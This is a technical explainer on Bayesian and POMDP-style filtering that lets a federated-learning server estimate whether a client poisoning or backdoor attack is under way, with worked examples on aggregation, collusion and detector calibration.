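# Bayesian estimation of whether an attack is under way during federated training

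## Federated training and what the server cannot see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, such as phones, vehicles or hospitals. A central server sends the model to these owners, called clients, which train it on their own data and send back their changes for the server to combine. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and Google and Apple have since used it for phone keyboards and voice recognition. A client can return a change that harms the model, and the server has no direct way to tell because it never sees the data.

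The server can estimate the probability that an attack is under way. In the Bayesian approach, it updates this probability in every training cycle using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence. Most published work keeps a separate probability for each client. This differs from the probability for the system as a whole, and the two can move in opposite directions.

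### A training round

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a cycle of training, or round, into five steps:

1. The server selects clients.
2. The clients download the current model.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data and computes an update, meaning the change that this training made to the model's parameters.
4. The server combines the updates by an aggregation rule.
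5. The server applies the result to the model, and the next round begins.

Training one model on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds with 50 to 5,000 devices in each, which produces far too many updates to inspect by hand. Because some devices drop out, the algorithm in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) selects 1.3 times as many devices as it needs and proceeds once enough of them have responded.

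The usual aggregation rule is a weighted average. If client $k$ trained on $n_k$ examples and returned the update $\Delta_k$, and the participating clients hold $n$ examples in total, the model moves from $w_t$ to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

Suppose ten hospitals are training a classifier for X-ray images, and one of its parameters is currently 2.000. Each client's update is weighted by its share of the 1,000 images. Clients 1 to 8 hold 100 images each (weight 0.10), client 9 holds 50 (0.05) and client 10 holds 150 (0.15). Client 9 has unusual patients and returns an update of +0.40, while the other nine return +0.10. The weighted average is 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.115, so the parameter becomes 2.115. If client 10 had returned −0.50 instead, the average would have been 0.025 and the parameter 2.025, so one client in ten would have cancelled more than three quarters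 of the round's change.

The weights are also a weak point, since the server knows $n_k$ only from the client's own report. Client 10 could take half of the total weight by claiming 850 images. For this reason, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on federated training, gives every client the same weight. Other rules limit the influence of extreme values. For example, the median of the ten updates is +0.10 whether or not client 10 is honest. But the median also discards the useful information in client 9's update, and Avent and colleagues report work in which several such robust rules did little against poisoned updates. The server therefore still needs to know whether someone is attacking, even if it uses a better average.

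### Kinds of attack

In a sign-flipping attack, a malicious client reverses the direction of its update, moving the model away from what it would have learned from the client's data. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of such attacks, classifies sign-flipping as an attack that manipulates the update itself. Most attacks in this category aim to stop training from converging.

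In a label-flipping attack, the client trains in the normal way but on examples with false labels. *FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) studies vehicles that jointly learn to classify road surfaces from camera images. Malicious vehicles relabel "uneven" roads as "smooth", so a car that relies on the finished model may fail to slow down.

A backdoor makes a model misclassify inputs that contain a particular feature, called the trigger, while leaving it accurate on ordinary inputs. Avent and colleagues give the example of a classifier that mistakes a green car for a bird when a small mark appears in the picture. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so a server that monitors only accuracy may not detect the attack.

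### Why honest updates look unusual

Attacks are harder to detect because honest updates differ from one another. The updates would be roughly alike if every client's data were a random sample from one common pool (independent and identically distributed, or IID), but client data almost never are. McMahan and colleagues include non-IID data in their definition of the federated training problem because one user's data reflect that user's habits and do not represent the population. Avent and colleagues classify the differences between clients' data, each of which moves an honest update away from the rest. For example, people write the same word with different strokes, kangaroos appear almost only in photographs from Australia, and parked cars are covered in snow only in some regions.

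Client 9 in the example returned +0.40 because of its patients. A malicious client could return the same value, and the server could not tell the two apart from the number alone. A detection score (a number computed from a round's updates that tends to be higher under attack) would rise in both cases. The spread of honest updates also makes attacks harder to detect, and Liu and Papadimitratos note that general-purpose detectors easily pass poisoned models as benign for this reason. Some attackers exploit this deliberately by keeping the size and variance of their updates close to those of honest clients.

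Honest updates also change over time. Phones usually train at night, when they are charging and on wi-fi, so the part of the world that supplies the data changes with the hour. A detection score could therefore drift upwards for several rounds with no attacker present, and this may look much like the start of an attack. Faults can affect honest updates too. Avent and colleagues mention software that inverts the pixels of images, low-resolution cameras and users who tap the wrong button. They consider such failures less damaging than attacks but potentially more common.

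### What secure aggregation hides

So far the server has seen each update, but many systems hide individual updates from it because they can leak private data. In a keyboard model, for example, certain parameters change only if the user typed a certain word. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates and no other information about any one of them. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose clients 1 and 2 each hold the value 10 (100 images times +0.10) and agree on 37. The server receives 47 and −27 and cannot recover either client's value from them, but their sum is still 20. The actual protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that each masked value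 looks uniformly random, and it still works if up to a third of the clients drop out.

When all ten hospitals mask their updates, the server learns a total of 115 over 1,000 images in the honest round and 25 in the round with the −0.50. Ten honest clients whose updates averaged 0.025 would also produce a total of 25, which could well happen late in training, when updates shrink. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a variant of the protocol, lists among its drawbacks that the server can no longer detect bad clients.

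The server still has some evidence. In the scheme of *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients first test the current model on their own data and report the loss, a measure of its error. The server uses these reports to estimate how good the combined model is and adjust each client's reputation, without looking at any individual update. Malicious clients can also misreport their losses, and a rise in the overall loss is mainly evidence about the round and does not by itself show which client caused it.

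### Three questions

A server can try to infer whether an update is bad, whether a client is malicious, and whether an attack is under way. An update is one message in one round. The client state, honest or malicious, may stay the same for the whole of training. The threat state describes the whole system in a given round. It is "attack under way" if at least one client is deliberately sending a harmful update, and "quiet" otherwise.

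Whether a client is malicious, whether its update is bad and whether an attack is under way can have different answers in the same round. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an "on-off" form of label-flipping, in which a malicious client behaves honestly to build a good record, attacks, and then behaves honestly again to repair it. Suppose that client 10 is the only malicious hospital and is in one of its honest spells, while a software fault at client 9, an honest hospital, has begun to invert X-ray images. Client 9 then sends a bad update and client 10 sends a good one, although no attack is under way. A server that judged clients by this round's updates would exclude the honest hospital, and it would raise a false alarm if it also treated the bad update as a sign of attack.

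When the server selects clients at random, whether an attacker is present and whether an attack is active in a given round are also separate questions. In one set-up of Dao and colleagues, the attacker controls ten of 100 clients. The server draws ten clients per round, and the malicious ones poison their updates whenever they are drawn. A draw has about a 33% chance of containing no malicious client, so the threat state is quiet in roughly a third of the rounds of a 300-round attack, although the same ten clients are malicious throughout. An operator who wants the probability that an attacker is present at all, active this round or not, has to define the hidden state differently before computing anything.

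Liu and Papadimitratos treat the first two questions separately. Their method groups each round's updates to pick out the poisoned ones, then lowers a client's rating if its update looked bad and raises it otherwise. A client whose rating falls below a threshold has to leave. This requires the server to recognise clients from one round to the next, which it can do with hospitals but often not with phones. In large deployments, according to Avent and colleagues, the server cannot address devices individually and each will probably take part only once. Records of individual clients would then contain almost no data, but the server could still carry over from round to round a probability that the system as a whole is under attack.

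### One round of evidence

Let the server raise an alarm whenever the detection score exceeds a threshold. Before it looks at the score it holds a prior, the probability of attack given everything up to that point. It also needs two likelihoods: how probable an alarm is under attack, and how probable an alarm is in a quiet round. Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior, the probability of attack once the alarm has counted:

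$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})\,P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})\,P(\text{attack}) + P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{quiet})\,P(\text{quiet})}$$

If the prior probability of an attack in a given round is 0.05, and the alarm goes off with probability 0.60 under attack and 0.10 otherwise, the posterior probability of an attack after an alarm is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.095) = 0.24. Of 1,000 such rounds, 50 contain an attack and 30 of those set off the alarm, while 95 of the 950 rounds without an attack also set it off, so 30 of 125 alarms are real. These figures are invented, and those of a real detector have to be measured.

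The alarm is six times as probable in a round with an attack as in a round without one (a likelihood ratio of 6). Even so, there is probably no attack, because the alarm raises the probability of one from 0.05 to only about 0.24. Without an alarm, the probability falls only to about 0.023, because the detector misses four attacks in ten.

A server that excluded clients at an attack probability of 0.24 would be acting on a false alarm about three times in four, and would lose honest data each time. If it instead reset the probability to 0.05 for the next round, it could not combine the evidence from repeated alarms, which a lasting attack tends to produce. This is a reason to carry the 0.24 forward as the starting point for the next round. The round-by-round formula does this, with some allowance for attacks that start or stop between rounds.

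An on-off client exploits the server's memory of earlier rounds by behaving honestly for stretches to gain trust, then attacking. Evidence that builds up over many rounds may also come too late, since a single poisoned round can be enough to plant a backdoor, according to work that Avent and colleagues review.

### An attack under way and a damaged model

The posterior concerns what clients are doing now, but the model also retains the effects of earlier rounds. After the round with the −0.50 update, the hospitals' parameter is 2.025 when it should be 2.115. The next round starts from that value even if all ten clients are now honest and the probability of attack has dropped to 0.02. Honest updates may well correct this parameter before long. A backdoor is likely to fade more slowly, because honest clients rarely have the trigger in their data and so their training does little to remove it.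 Avent and colleagues cite experiments in federated meta-learning, which trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks, where backdoors from a one-shot attack lasted for tens of rounds. Dao and colleagues continue training for 300 rounds after the attack stops to measure how long each backdoor lasts.

By the time a client's rating has fallen far enough for exclusion, the server may already have accepted several of its bad updates as benign. Liu and Papadimitratos call the poison that remains "residual", and their method removes the excluded client's past contributions, a procedure known as machine unlearning. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) addresses the same problem by estimating the harmful contribution from each detected client's recent updates. Both methods require identifying the clients whose contributions should be undone, which cannot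 be done from the probability that the system is under attack alone.

An operator can conclude from a posterior of 0.02 that probably nobody is attacking in this round, but finding out whether the model is clean requires testing the model itself. Liu and Papadimitratos run such a test during training. They measure how often the model still recognises the class under attack and how often it gives the attacker's label instead, and they discard a model that does too badly. This works once the server has identified the two classes involved. If a backdoor has an unknown trigger, the server doesn't know which inputs to try.

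## Derivation of the round-by-round estimate

An attack may start or stop between rounds, so the posterior from the last round is slightly out of date. The server first predicts the current threat state from that posterior alone, then corrects the prediction with the new evidence.

### Prediction and correction

Let $p$ be the posterior after the previous round. Let $a$ be the probability that an attack starts between a quiet round and the next one, and $d$ the probability that an attack under way stops. The new round can contain an attack in two ways. Either the last round was quiet and an attack has started, with probability $a(1-p)$, or an attack was already under way and has continued, with probability $(1-d)p$. The predicted probability is the sum:

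$$\hat p = a(1-p) + (1-d)\,p .$$

*Bernoulli Filtering for Multi-Sensor Tracking with Thresholded Measurements* (2026), a paper on tracking moving objects, contains the same formula. There, $a$ is the probability that an object appears, and $1-d$ is the probability that an existing object survives to the next time step.

The correction is Bayes' rule with $\hat p$ as the prior. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite, so that a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. Bayes' rule gives one expression for "attack under way" and another for "quiet", and both have the same denominator. Dividing the first by the second cancels it:

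$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \Lambda\,\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{quiet})} .$$

Here $p'$ is the new posterior and $\Lambda$ the likelihood ratio. If $O$ stands for the old posterior odds and $O'$ for the new ones, the two steps combine into

$$O' = \Lambda\,\frac{(1-d)\,O + a}{d\,O + 1 - a} .$$

Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, derive this equation for an animal or person judging which of two conditions currently holds. If $a=d=0$, it reduces to the static accumulator, which multiplies the odds by each new likelihood ratio. If only $d=0$, an attack can start but never stop, and the equation becomes a standard model for detecting a single change. *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task*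 (2019) connects such problems to signal processing, where the procedure is called filtering a hidden Markov model.

The equation holds only if the chance that an attack starts or stops depends on the current threat state and not on how long that state has lasted. If attacks always ran for exactly ten rounds, for example, the server would need to know when the current one began. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues point out that without this property an observer has to go back over all earlier evidence at every step.

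The evidence from each round must also depend only on that round's threat state. The software fault that inverts images at client 9 violates this, because it may set off the alarm in several consecutive rounds. The server would then count one fault as several independent signs of attack.

Finally, the server has to know $a$ and $d$. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) studies an observer who must learn the rate of change while making observations, and finds that the number of quantities to track grows with every observation.

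### Six rounds by hand

Suppose a detector raises an alarm in 70% of attack rounds and 10% of quiet rounds. These rates are chosen for easy arithmetic, and real ones have to be measured. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.10 = 7, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 7. A round without an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.90 = 1/3, so it divides the odds by 3.

Let $a=0.02$ and $d=0.10$, so that quiet spells last 50 rounds on average and attacks last ten. The prediction simplifies to $\hat p = 0.02 + 0.88p$. The server starts from a probability of 0.05. The detector is silent for one round, raises an alarm in each of the next three, and is silent for two more. The last column of the table gives the posterior of a static accumulator with the same starting probability and evidence.

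| Round | Evidence | Predicted probability | Odds before evidence | Odds after evidence | Posterior | Static posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | silence | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | alarm | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.289 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 3 | alarm | 0.217 | 0.277 | 1.94 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 4 | alarm | 0.601 | 1.51 | 10.5 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 5 | silence | 0.824 | 4.67 | 1.56 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
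| 6 | silence | 0.556 | 1.25 | 0.417 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

In round 2, the prediction is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.022 = 0.040, which corresponds to odds of 0.041. The alarm raises the odds to 0.289, which gives a probability of 0.289/1.289 = 0.22. An attack becomes probable only after a second alarm. The detector misses three attack rounds in ten, so the posterior is still 0.61 after round 5, which produces no alarm.

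The filter rises and falls faster than the static accumulator because it gives recent evidence more weight. The order of the evidence therefore matters, as it should for a server that has to decide what to do now. With the same three alarms and three silences, the filter ends at 0.13 if the alarms come first and at 0.89 if they come last. The static accumulator ends at 0.40 in any order, since it multiplies the same six factors.

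### The long-run prior

Suppose the detector fails and the server receives no evidence for many rounds. It can still apply the prediction step, which settles where $p = a(1-p)+(1-d)p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p_\infty = \frac{a}{a+d} .$$

In the example this is 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17. It is also the long-run share of rounds that contain an attack, because an average cycle has 50 quiet rounds and ten attack rounds. Each prediction multiplies the distance between the posterior and 0.17 by $1-a-d = 0.88$. Without evidence, a posterior of 0.91 would fall to 0.82 after one round and move about halfway to 0.17 after five or six.

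The starting value of 0.05 lies below the long-run prior. This is reasonable if the operator has just checked the clients and considers an attack less likely than usual, but the effect of that check fades at the same rate as any other old evidence. An operator who believes attacks are present in only 1% of rounds must choose $a$ and $d$ to match. If attacks last ten rounds, $a$ must be about 0.001.

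If the detector runs and raises no alarm, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 3. If it doesn't run, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prediction. A server that records a crashed detector as "no alarm" would therefore wrongly lower its estimated probability of an attack, even though one may well be continuing.

### Log-odds

Repeated multiplication becomes addition if the server stores the logarithm of the odds, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The update is then

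$$\ell' = \ln \Lambda + \ln\frac{(1-d)\,e^{\ell}+a}{d\,e^{\ell}+1-a} .$$

For the case where both switches are equally likely, *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) calls the first term "current evidence" and the second "discounted prior belief". When $a=d=0$, the second term is $\ell$, so the server keeps a running total. An alarm adds 1.95 to it and a silence subtracts 1.10, so it takes nearly two silences to offset one alarm.

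When attacks can start and stop, the second term moves the total towards the log-odds of the long-run prior, which are −1.61 here. Before round 5 the total is 2.36. The prediction lowers it to 1.54, and the silence then lowers it to 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61. Before round 1 the total is below the long-run value, so the second term raises it from −2.94 to −2.68.

This pull becomes stronger as the total moves further from the long-run prior, which keeps the posterior within limits. If the detector raised an alarm in every round, the posterior would level off near 0.98, because each round brings a 10% chance that the attack has just stopped. With no alarms at all, it would settle near 0.01. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues describe the same saturation, showing that even an ideal observer never becomes certain in a changing environment. A static accumulator has no such limits,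 so a long run of rounds without alarms can push its total so low that a later attack must trigger many alarms to bring it back up.

### When to act

A probability is useful to the server only if it affects what the server does. Suppose the server has one defensive measure, such as replacing the weighted average with the median for a round. Activating it in a quiet round costs $c_F$, because the median discards useful information such as client 9's. Leaving it off during an attack costs $c_M$. If the other two combinations cost nothing, activation has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_F$ and inaction one of $p\,c_M$. The server should activate the measure when the first is smaller, which means when

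$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M} .$$

If a false activation has a loss of 1 and a missed attack has a loss of 9, the threshold is 1/10 = 0.1. It is low because one missed attack is as bad as nine false activations. In the worked example, the measure would be active from round 2 to round 6. Two more silences would bring the posterior to 0.11 and then 0.04, so the server would switch the measure off in round 8.

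With a threshold of 0.1, the server activates the measure at every alarm, because even after a very long silence one alarm raises the posterior from 0.01 to 0.17. The filter then affects only how long the measure stays on. One silence after a lone alarm switches it off, while the three alarms in the example keep it on for three rounds longer. If the two errors are equally serious, the threshold is 0.5 and the server needs two successive alarms after a long silence, which raise the posterior to 0.59. At a threshold of 0.99 the server would never act, because the posterior cannot exceed 0.98.

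The measure may stop only part of the damage. If the median halves it, an attack still causes a loss of 4.5 with the measure on, so activation prevents a loss of 4.5 instead of 9. The threshold rises to 1/(1 + 4.5) = 0.18, and a single alarm after a long run without alarms no longer quite justifies activation. A server that chooses its aggregation rule after the updates arrive can use the posterior for that round. If it has to prepare the measure before the round begins, for instance by inviting different clients, it should use the prediction for that round. After round 4, the prediction for the next round is 0.82, while the posterior is 0.91.

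This rule considers each round separately, but an undetected attack may leave a lasting backdoor, and some defensive measures are hard to reverse. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) analyses such a problem for a company's computer network. An intrusion starts with probability 0.01 in each time step and then continues until the defender has taken enough actions. The defender can revoke user certificates, then block suspicious addresses, and finally close the network's gateway to everyone.

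They prove that the best policy for a single action is still to act once the probability of intrusion reaches a threshold. With several actions, the same holds if higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion, and the threshold never falls as fewer actions remain. The defender therefore needs at least as much confidence to close the gateway as to revoke certificates.

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) reaches a similar result for servers that an operator can restore to a clean state. The threshold there rises as the next scheduled restoration approaches, because an intrusion has less time to do harm. The threshold form therefore also applies to decisions with long-term effects, but the threshold's value has to be found by optimising over many rounds instead of being calculated from two costs.

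### More than two states

With two states, the server can't distinguish a system with no attacker from one whose attacker is temporarily behaving honestly. On-off clients make this distinction important. Adding a third state solves the problem in principle. "Quiet" now means that no attacker is present, "dormant" means that one is present but sends only honest updates, and "active" means that an attack is under way.

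The two steps stay the same for any number of states. If $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and $f_j$ the probability of the new evidence in state $j$, then

$$p'_j = \frac{f_j \sum_i T_{ij}\,p_i}{\sum_k f_k \sum_i T_{ik}\,p_i} .$$

The sum in the numerator is the prediction, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues also derive this version and show that, for a given observation time, accuracy falls as the number of states grows.

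Suppose the threat state moves between rounds with the following probabilities.

| From | To quiet | To dormant | To active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Dormant | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Active | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

After several alarms, the server assigns probabilities of 0.20 to quiet, 0.20 to dormant and 0.60 to active. The predicted probabilities for the next round are 0.206, 0.334 and 0.460. In that round the detector is silent. A dormant attacker sends honest updates, so silence has a probability of 0.90 in both the quiet and the dormant state and 0.30 in the active one. Multiplying the predictions by these probabilities and rescaling gives 0.30, 0.48 and 0.22.

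The probability of an active attack has dropped from 0.60 to 0.22, but the probability that an attacker is present has dropped only from 0.80 to 0.70. After a second silence, they are 0.10 and 0.62. At that point the server could reasonably return to the ordinary average and still refuse to restore its clients' trust ratings.

A single round's evidence cannot separate quiet from dormant, because both states produce alarms at the same rate. The server can tell them apart only through the transition probabilities, which here imply that an attacker who has just fallen silent has probably not left. If these probabilities are wrong, the estimate of 0.62 is wrong too, and a long run of rounds without alarms corrects it only slowly.

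States can also represent types of attack. Suppose the detector raises an alarm in 90% of rounds with sign-flipping and 30% of rounds with a backdoor, and that both are equally probable if there is an attack. A two-state filter would use the average, 60%. But after one alarm during a continuing attack, sign-flipping is three times as probable as a backdoor, so the chance of another alarm is 75%. After one round without an alarm, the chance of an alarm in the next is about 38%.

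Assuming a fixed rate of 60% therefore makes the estimate less accurate, especially after long silences, because these are evidence both of a quiet system and of an attack that the detector rarely catches. A filter with separate states for the two types of attack handles this correctly, but it needs more transition probabilities. Two states require two, three require six and five require twenty. An operator who has seen few attacks will have to guess most of these probabilities.

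### Evidence that depends on the server's last action

So far we have assumed that the detector's alarm rates don't depend on what the server does, but defensive measures can change them. Suppose that after round 4 the server starts to limit the size of every update before the detector examines it. Poisoned updates now look more like honest ones, and the alarm rate under attack falls from 70% to 20%, while the rate in rounds without an attack stays at 10%. The likelihood ratio for a round with no alarm is then 0.80/0.90 = 0.89, so silence is only weak evidence against an attack.

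With the correct ratio, the posterior falls from 0.91 to 0.81 after the silence in round 5, and to 0.71 after the silence in round 6. A server that keeps dividing by 3 arrives at 0.29 and may then lift the limit, even though the limit was the main cause of the silence.

The remedy is to make the likelihoods depend on the action, and the transition probabilities as well if the action can end an attack. Hammar and Stadler give the general update. In the notation used here, if the server last took action $u$, then

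$$p'_j \propto f_j(\text{evidence}\mid u)\sum_i T_{ij}(u)\,p_i ,$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. In their own network model, the evidence depends only on whether an intrusion is under way. In *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, it is the transitions that depend on the action: without a restoration, a compromised server becomes healthy again only if someone happens to update its software.

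These elements, together with costs or rewards, form a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The decision-maker never sees the state, so it acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (2020) describes the belief as a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the defender has computed it, the earlier actions and observations contain no further information about the current state. The filter is the part of a POMDP that keeps the belief up to date. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), an application to the networks that run industrial equipment, recomputes such a belief at every step.

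A POMDP also lets the server choose actions that gather information. *TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies this to federated training. In each round, the server chooses some clients for an audit that uses few resources but gives the wrong answer with probability $q$. If $q$ were 0.2, a verdict of "malicious" would multiply the odds that the client is malicious by 0.8/0.2 = 4. An unaudited client provides no evidence, so the server must weigh the resources each audit uses against the information it could provide. Once one explanation is probable enough, the server orders a thorough, more resource-intensive audit of the suspects.

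*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) also treats the defence as a POMDP, but its belief update for each client has no transition step, so it accumulates evidence as if the client's state never changed.

Updating a belief takes a few multiplications, but choosing the best action for every possible belief is far harder. Hammar and Stadler note that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient method is known. They use their threshold result to simplify the search. Their algorithm simulates attacks with two slightly different sets of thresholds, compares the rewards, moves the thresholds in the better direction, and repeats until the thresholds stop changing much. The server then only has to compare its belief with a few thresholds.

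### From client beliefs to a system belief

Suppose the server keeps only a probability $p_i$ that each client $i$ is malicious. If the clients are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another, the probability that at least one of $N$ clients is malicious is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) .$$

For 100 clients, each with a 1% chance of being an attacker, the formula gives a probability of $1-0.99^{100} = 0.63$ that at least one is an attacker, even though the server has no reason to suspect any particular client.

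This number depends heavily on differences that the server cannot measure. If each of the 100 clients had a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.10. Few records of a client's behaviour are long enough to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and a server often starts by assigning every client the same small value for convenience. That choice then determines the answer. With 1,000 clients at 1%, the formula gives more than 0.9999 before any update has arrived.

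The 0.63 is also the probability of the wrong event for many purposes. It is the probability that at least one of the 100 clients is malicious, but the decision to activate defences for one round should depend on the probability of an attack in that round. If the server draws ten of the clients, the probability that the draw includes a malicious one is $1-0.99^{10} = 0.10$. If malicious clients also attack in only half of their rounds, independently of each other, the probability of an attack in the round is 0.05.

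### Collusion

The most doubtful part of the formula is the assumption that clients turn malicious independently. In most studies of poisoning, a single attacker controls all the malicious clients, and they act together. Independence would be plausible if clients turned malicious one by one for unrelated reasons.

Suppose that with probability 0.10 an attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, chosen at random, and that otherwise there is no attacker. Each client is then malicious with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, as before, but the probability that at least one is malicious is now 0.10 instead of 0.63. The client probabilities alone do not determine this value. If 100 clients each have a 1% probability of being malicious, the probability that at least one is malicious can be anywhere from 1%, if either all are malicious or none is, to 100%, if exactly one always is.

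Collusion also changes what the server should infer from an audit. When a thorough audit proves that one client is malicious, the probability for each of the other 99 stays at 1% if clients are independent. If a single attacker controls ten clients, nine of those 99 must also be malicious, so the probability for each rises to 9%. When the server instead audits 50 clients at random and finds them all honest, there is still a 39% chance under independence that at least one of the rest is malicious. An attacker with ten clients would almost certainly have had at least one among the 50, so the probability of an attacker falls below 0.01%.

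*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* assumes that servers are compromised independently, on the grounds that they are in different locations and run different software. Its controller adds up the individual probabilities to estimate how many servers are healthy. This sum is safer than the product because it gives the correct expected number even without independence. However, both examples above have one malicious client on average, so the sum does not distinguish one malicious client in most training runs from ten in a few of them.

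Federated clients usually run the same software, so the argument from diversity is weaker for them. *StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) studies a server facing an attacker who poisons only some rounds. The server multiplies the client probabilities to obtain a joint belief about what all clients are doing, but in the experiments every compromised client takes the same action in a given round. If three compromised clients each attack with probability 0.5, the product gives a 12.5% chance that all three attack at once, whereas the actual chance is 50% because they act together. The joint probability is therefore an unreliable estimate of whether an attack is under way, although the server may still give compromised clients less weight, which is what the experiments measure.

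Su and colleagues avoid the product by keeping a probability for every combination of honest and malicious clients. A suitable prior over these combinations could represent an attacker who controls exactly ten clients. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each added client, from 32 for five clients to about a million for twenty and more than $10^{30}$ for 100. They also assume that audit errors are independent between clients and that no client switches between honest and malicious.

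A cheaper way to allow for collusion is to put the threat state first. Suppose that in a quiet round every client is honest, and that under attack each is malicious with probability $r$. If $\Lambda_i$ is the likelihood ratio of client $i$'s update, malicious against honest, the likelihood ratio for the whole round is

$$\Lambda = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-r+r\Lambda_i\bigr) .$$

The server can insert this $\Lambda$ into the two-state filter. In an example with $r=0.1$ and a predicted probability of attack of 0.10, one client's update is 50 times as probable from a malicious client as from an honest one, and the other 99 updates are uninformative. The product is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9, and the probability of attack rises from 0.10 to 0.40. With the formula for independent clients, the same evidence would raise it from 0.63 to 0.75. Both methods assign the suspicious client a probability of 0.34. The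 probability for each of the other 99 clients stays at 0.01 under independence but rises to 0.04 with the threat state first, because a sign of one malicious client is then also a sign of more.

Weak signs from several clients can also make an attack likely when combined. Suppose ten clients use one software supplier, and there is a prior probability of 0.10 that an attacker has broken into the supplier and controls all ten. Each client then sends a mildly unusual update with a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Judged separately, each client's probability of being compromised rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. But the attacker controls all ten or none, so $r=1$ within this group and the ratios multiply to $1.3^{10} = 13.8$, which raises the probability of an attack to 0.61.

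That calculation assumes that honest updates vary independently, which may well fail in the same situation. A faulty release from the supplier could make all ten updates unusual at once without any attacker, and together they would then be little more evidence of an attack than one unusual update. Strong colluding attackers can also distort the comparison by pulling the combined model towards themselves, so that their updates resemble it more closely than the honest ones do. For this reason, Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, compare each update with the combined model and reject those that are unusually similar to it as well as those that are unusually different.

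## Measured detector errors and the choice of likelihoods and priors

A real server needs measured alarm rates in place of the 70% and 10% of the worked example, and it also needs a prior.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

The simplest way to estimate the likelihoods is to count alarms. Suppose an operator runs the detector in 100 quiet rounds and 20 rounds with a simulated attack, and gets 10 alarms in the quiet rounds and 14 in the attack rounds. The alarm rates are then 10% and 70%, which give the likelihood ratio of 7 in the worked example. With so few rounds, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 5.5% to 17% for false alarms and from 48% to 85% for detections, so likelihood ratios from about 3 to 15 would fit these counts.

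A binary alarm also treats a score just above the threshold like one far above it. The server can keep this information by fitting one probability density to the scores of quiet rounds and another to those of attack rounds. The likelihood ratio is then the ratio of the two densities at the observed score $s$. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and have mean 0 in quiet rounds and 1.8 under attack, this gives

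$$\Lambda(s) = e^{1.8s-1.62} .$$

A threshold of 1.28 reproduces the running detector's 10% false-alarm rate and 70% detection rate. The binary alarm gives every score above this threshold a likelihood ratio of 7, but the ratio computed from the score itself is about 2 for a score of 1.3 and 44 for a score of 3. A score of 1.2 sets off no alarm, so the binary version divides the odds of an attack by 3, even though this score is slightly more probable under attack.

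Fitted densities are least reliable in the tails. At a score of 5 the formula gives a ratio of about 1,600, because the normal curve implies that a quiet round produces such a score less than once in a million rounds. No operator has enough rounds to check this. If a software fault produces a score of 5 once in 1,000 rounds, the ratio is far too high.

Some detectors are classifiers that output a probability $q$ of attack. This output already contains a prior, namely the share $\pi$ of attacks among the training examples. Dividing by the training odds removes it:

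$$\Lambda = \frac{q}{1-q}\Big/\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} .$$

A detector output of 0.8 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 if half of the detector's training examples were attacks, and to 16 if a fifth were. This conversion requires the detector to be calibrated, so that about 80% of examples with an output of 0.8 are attacks.

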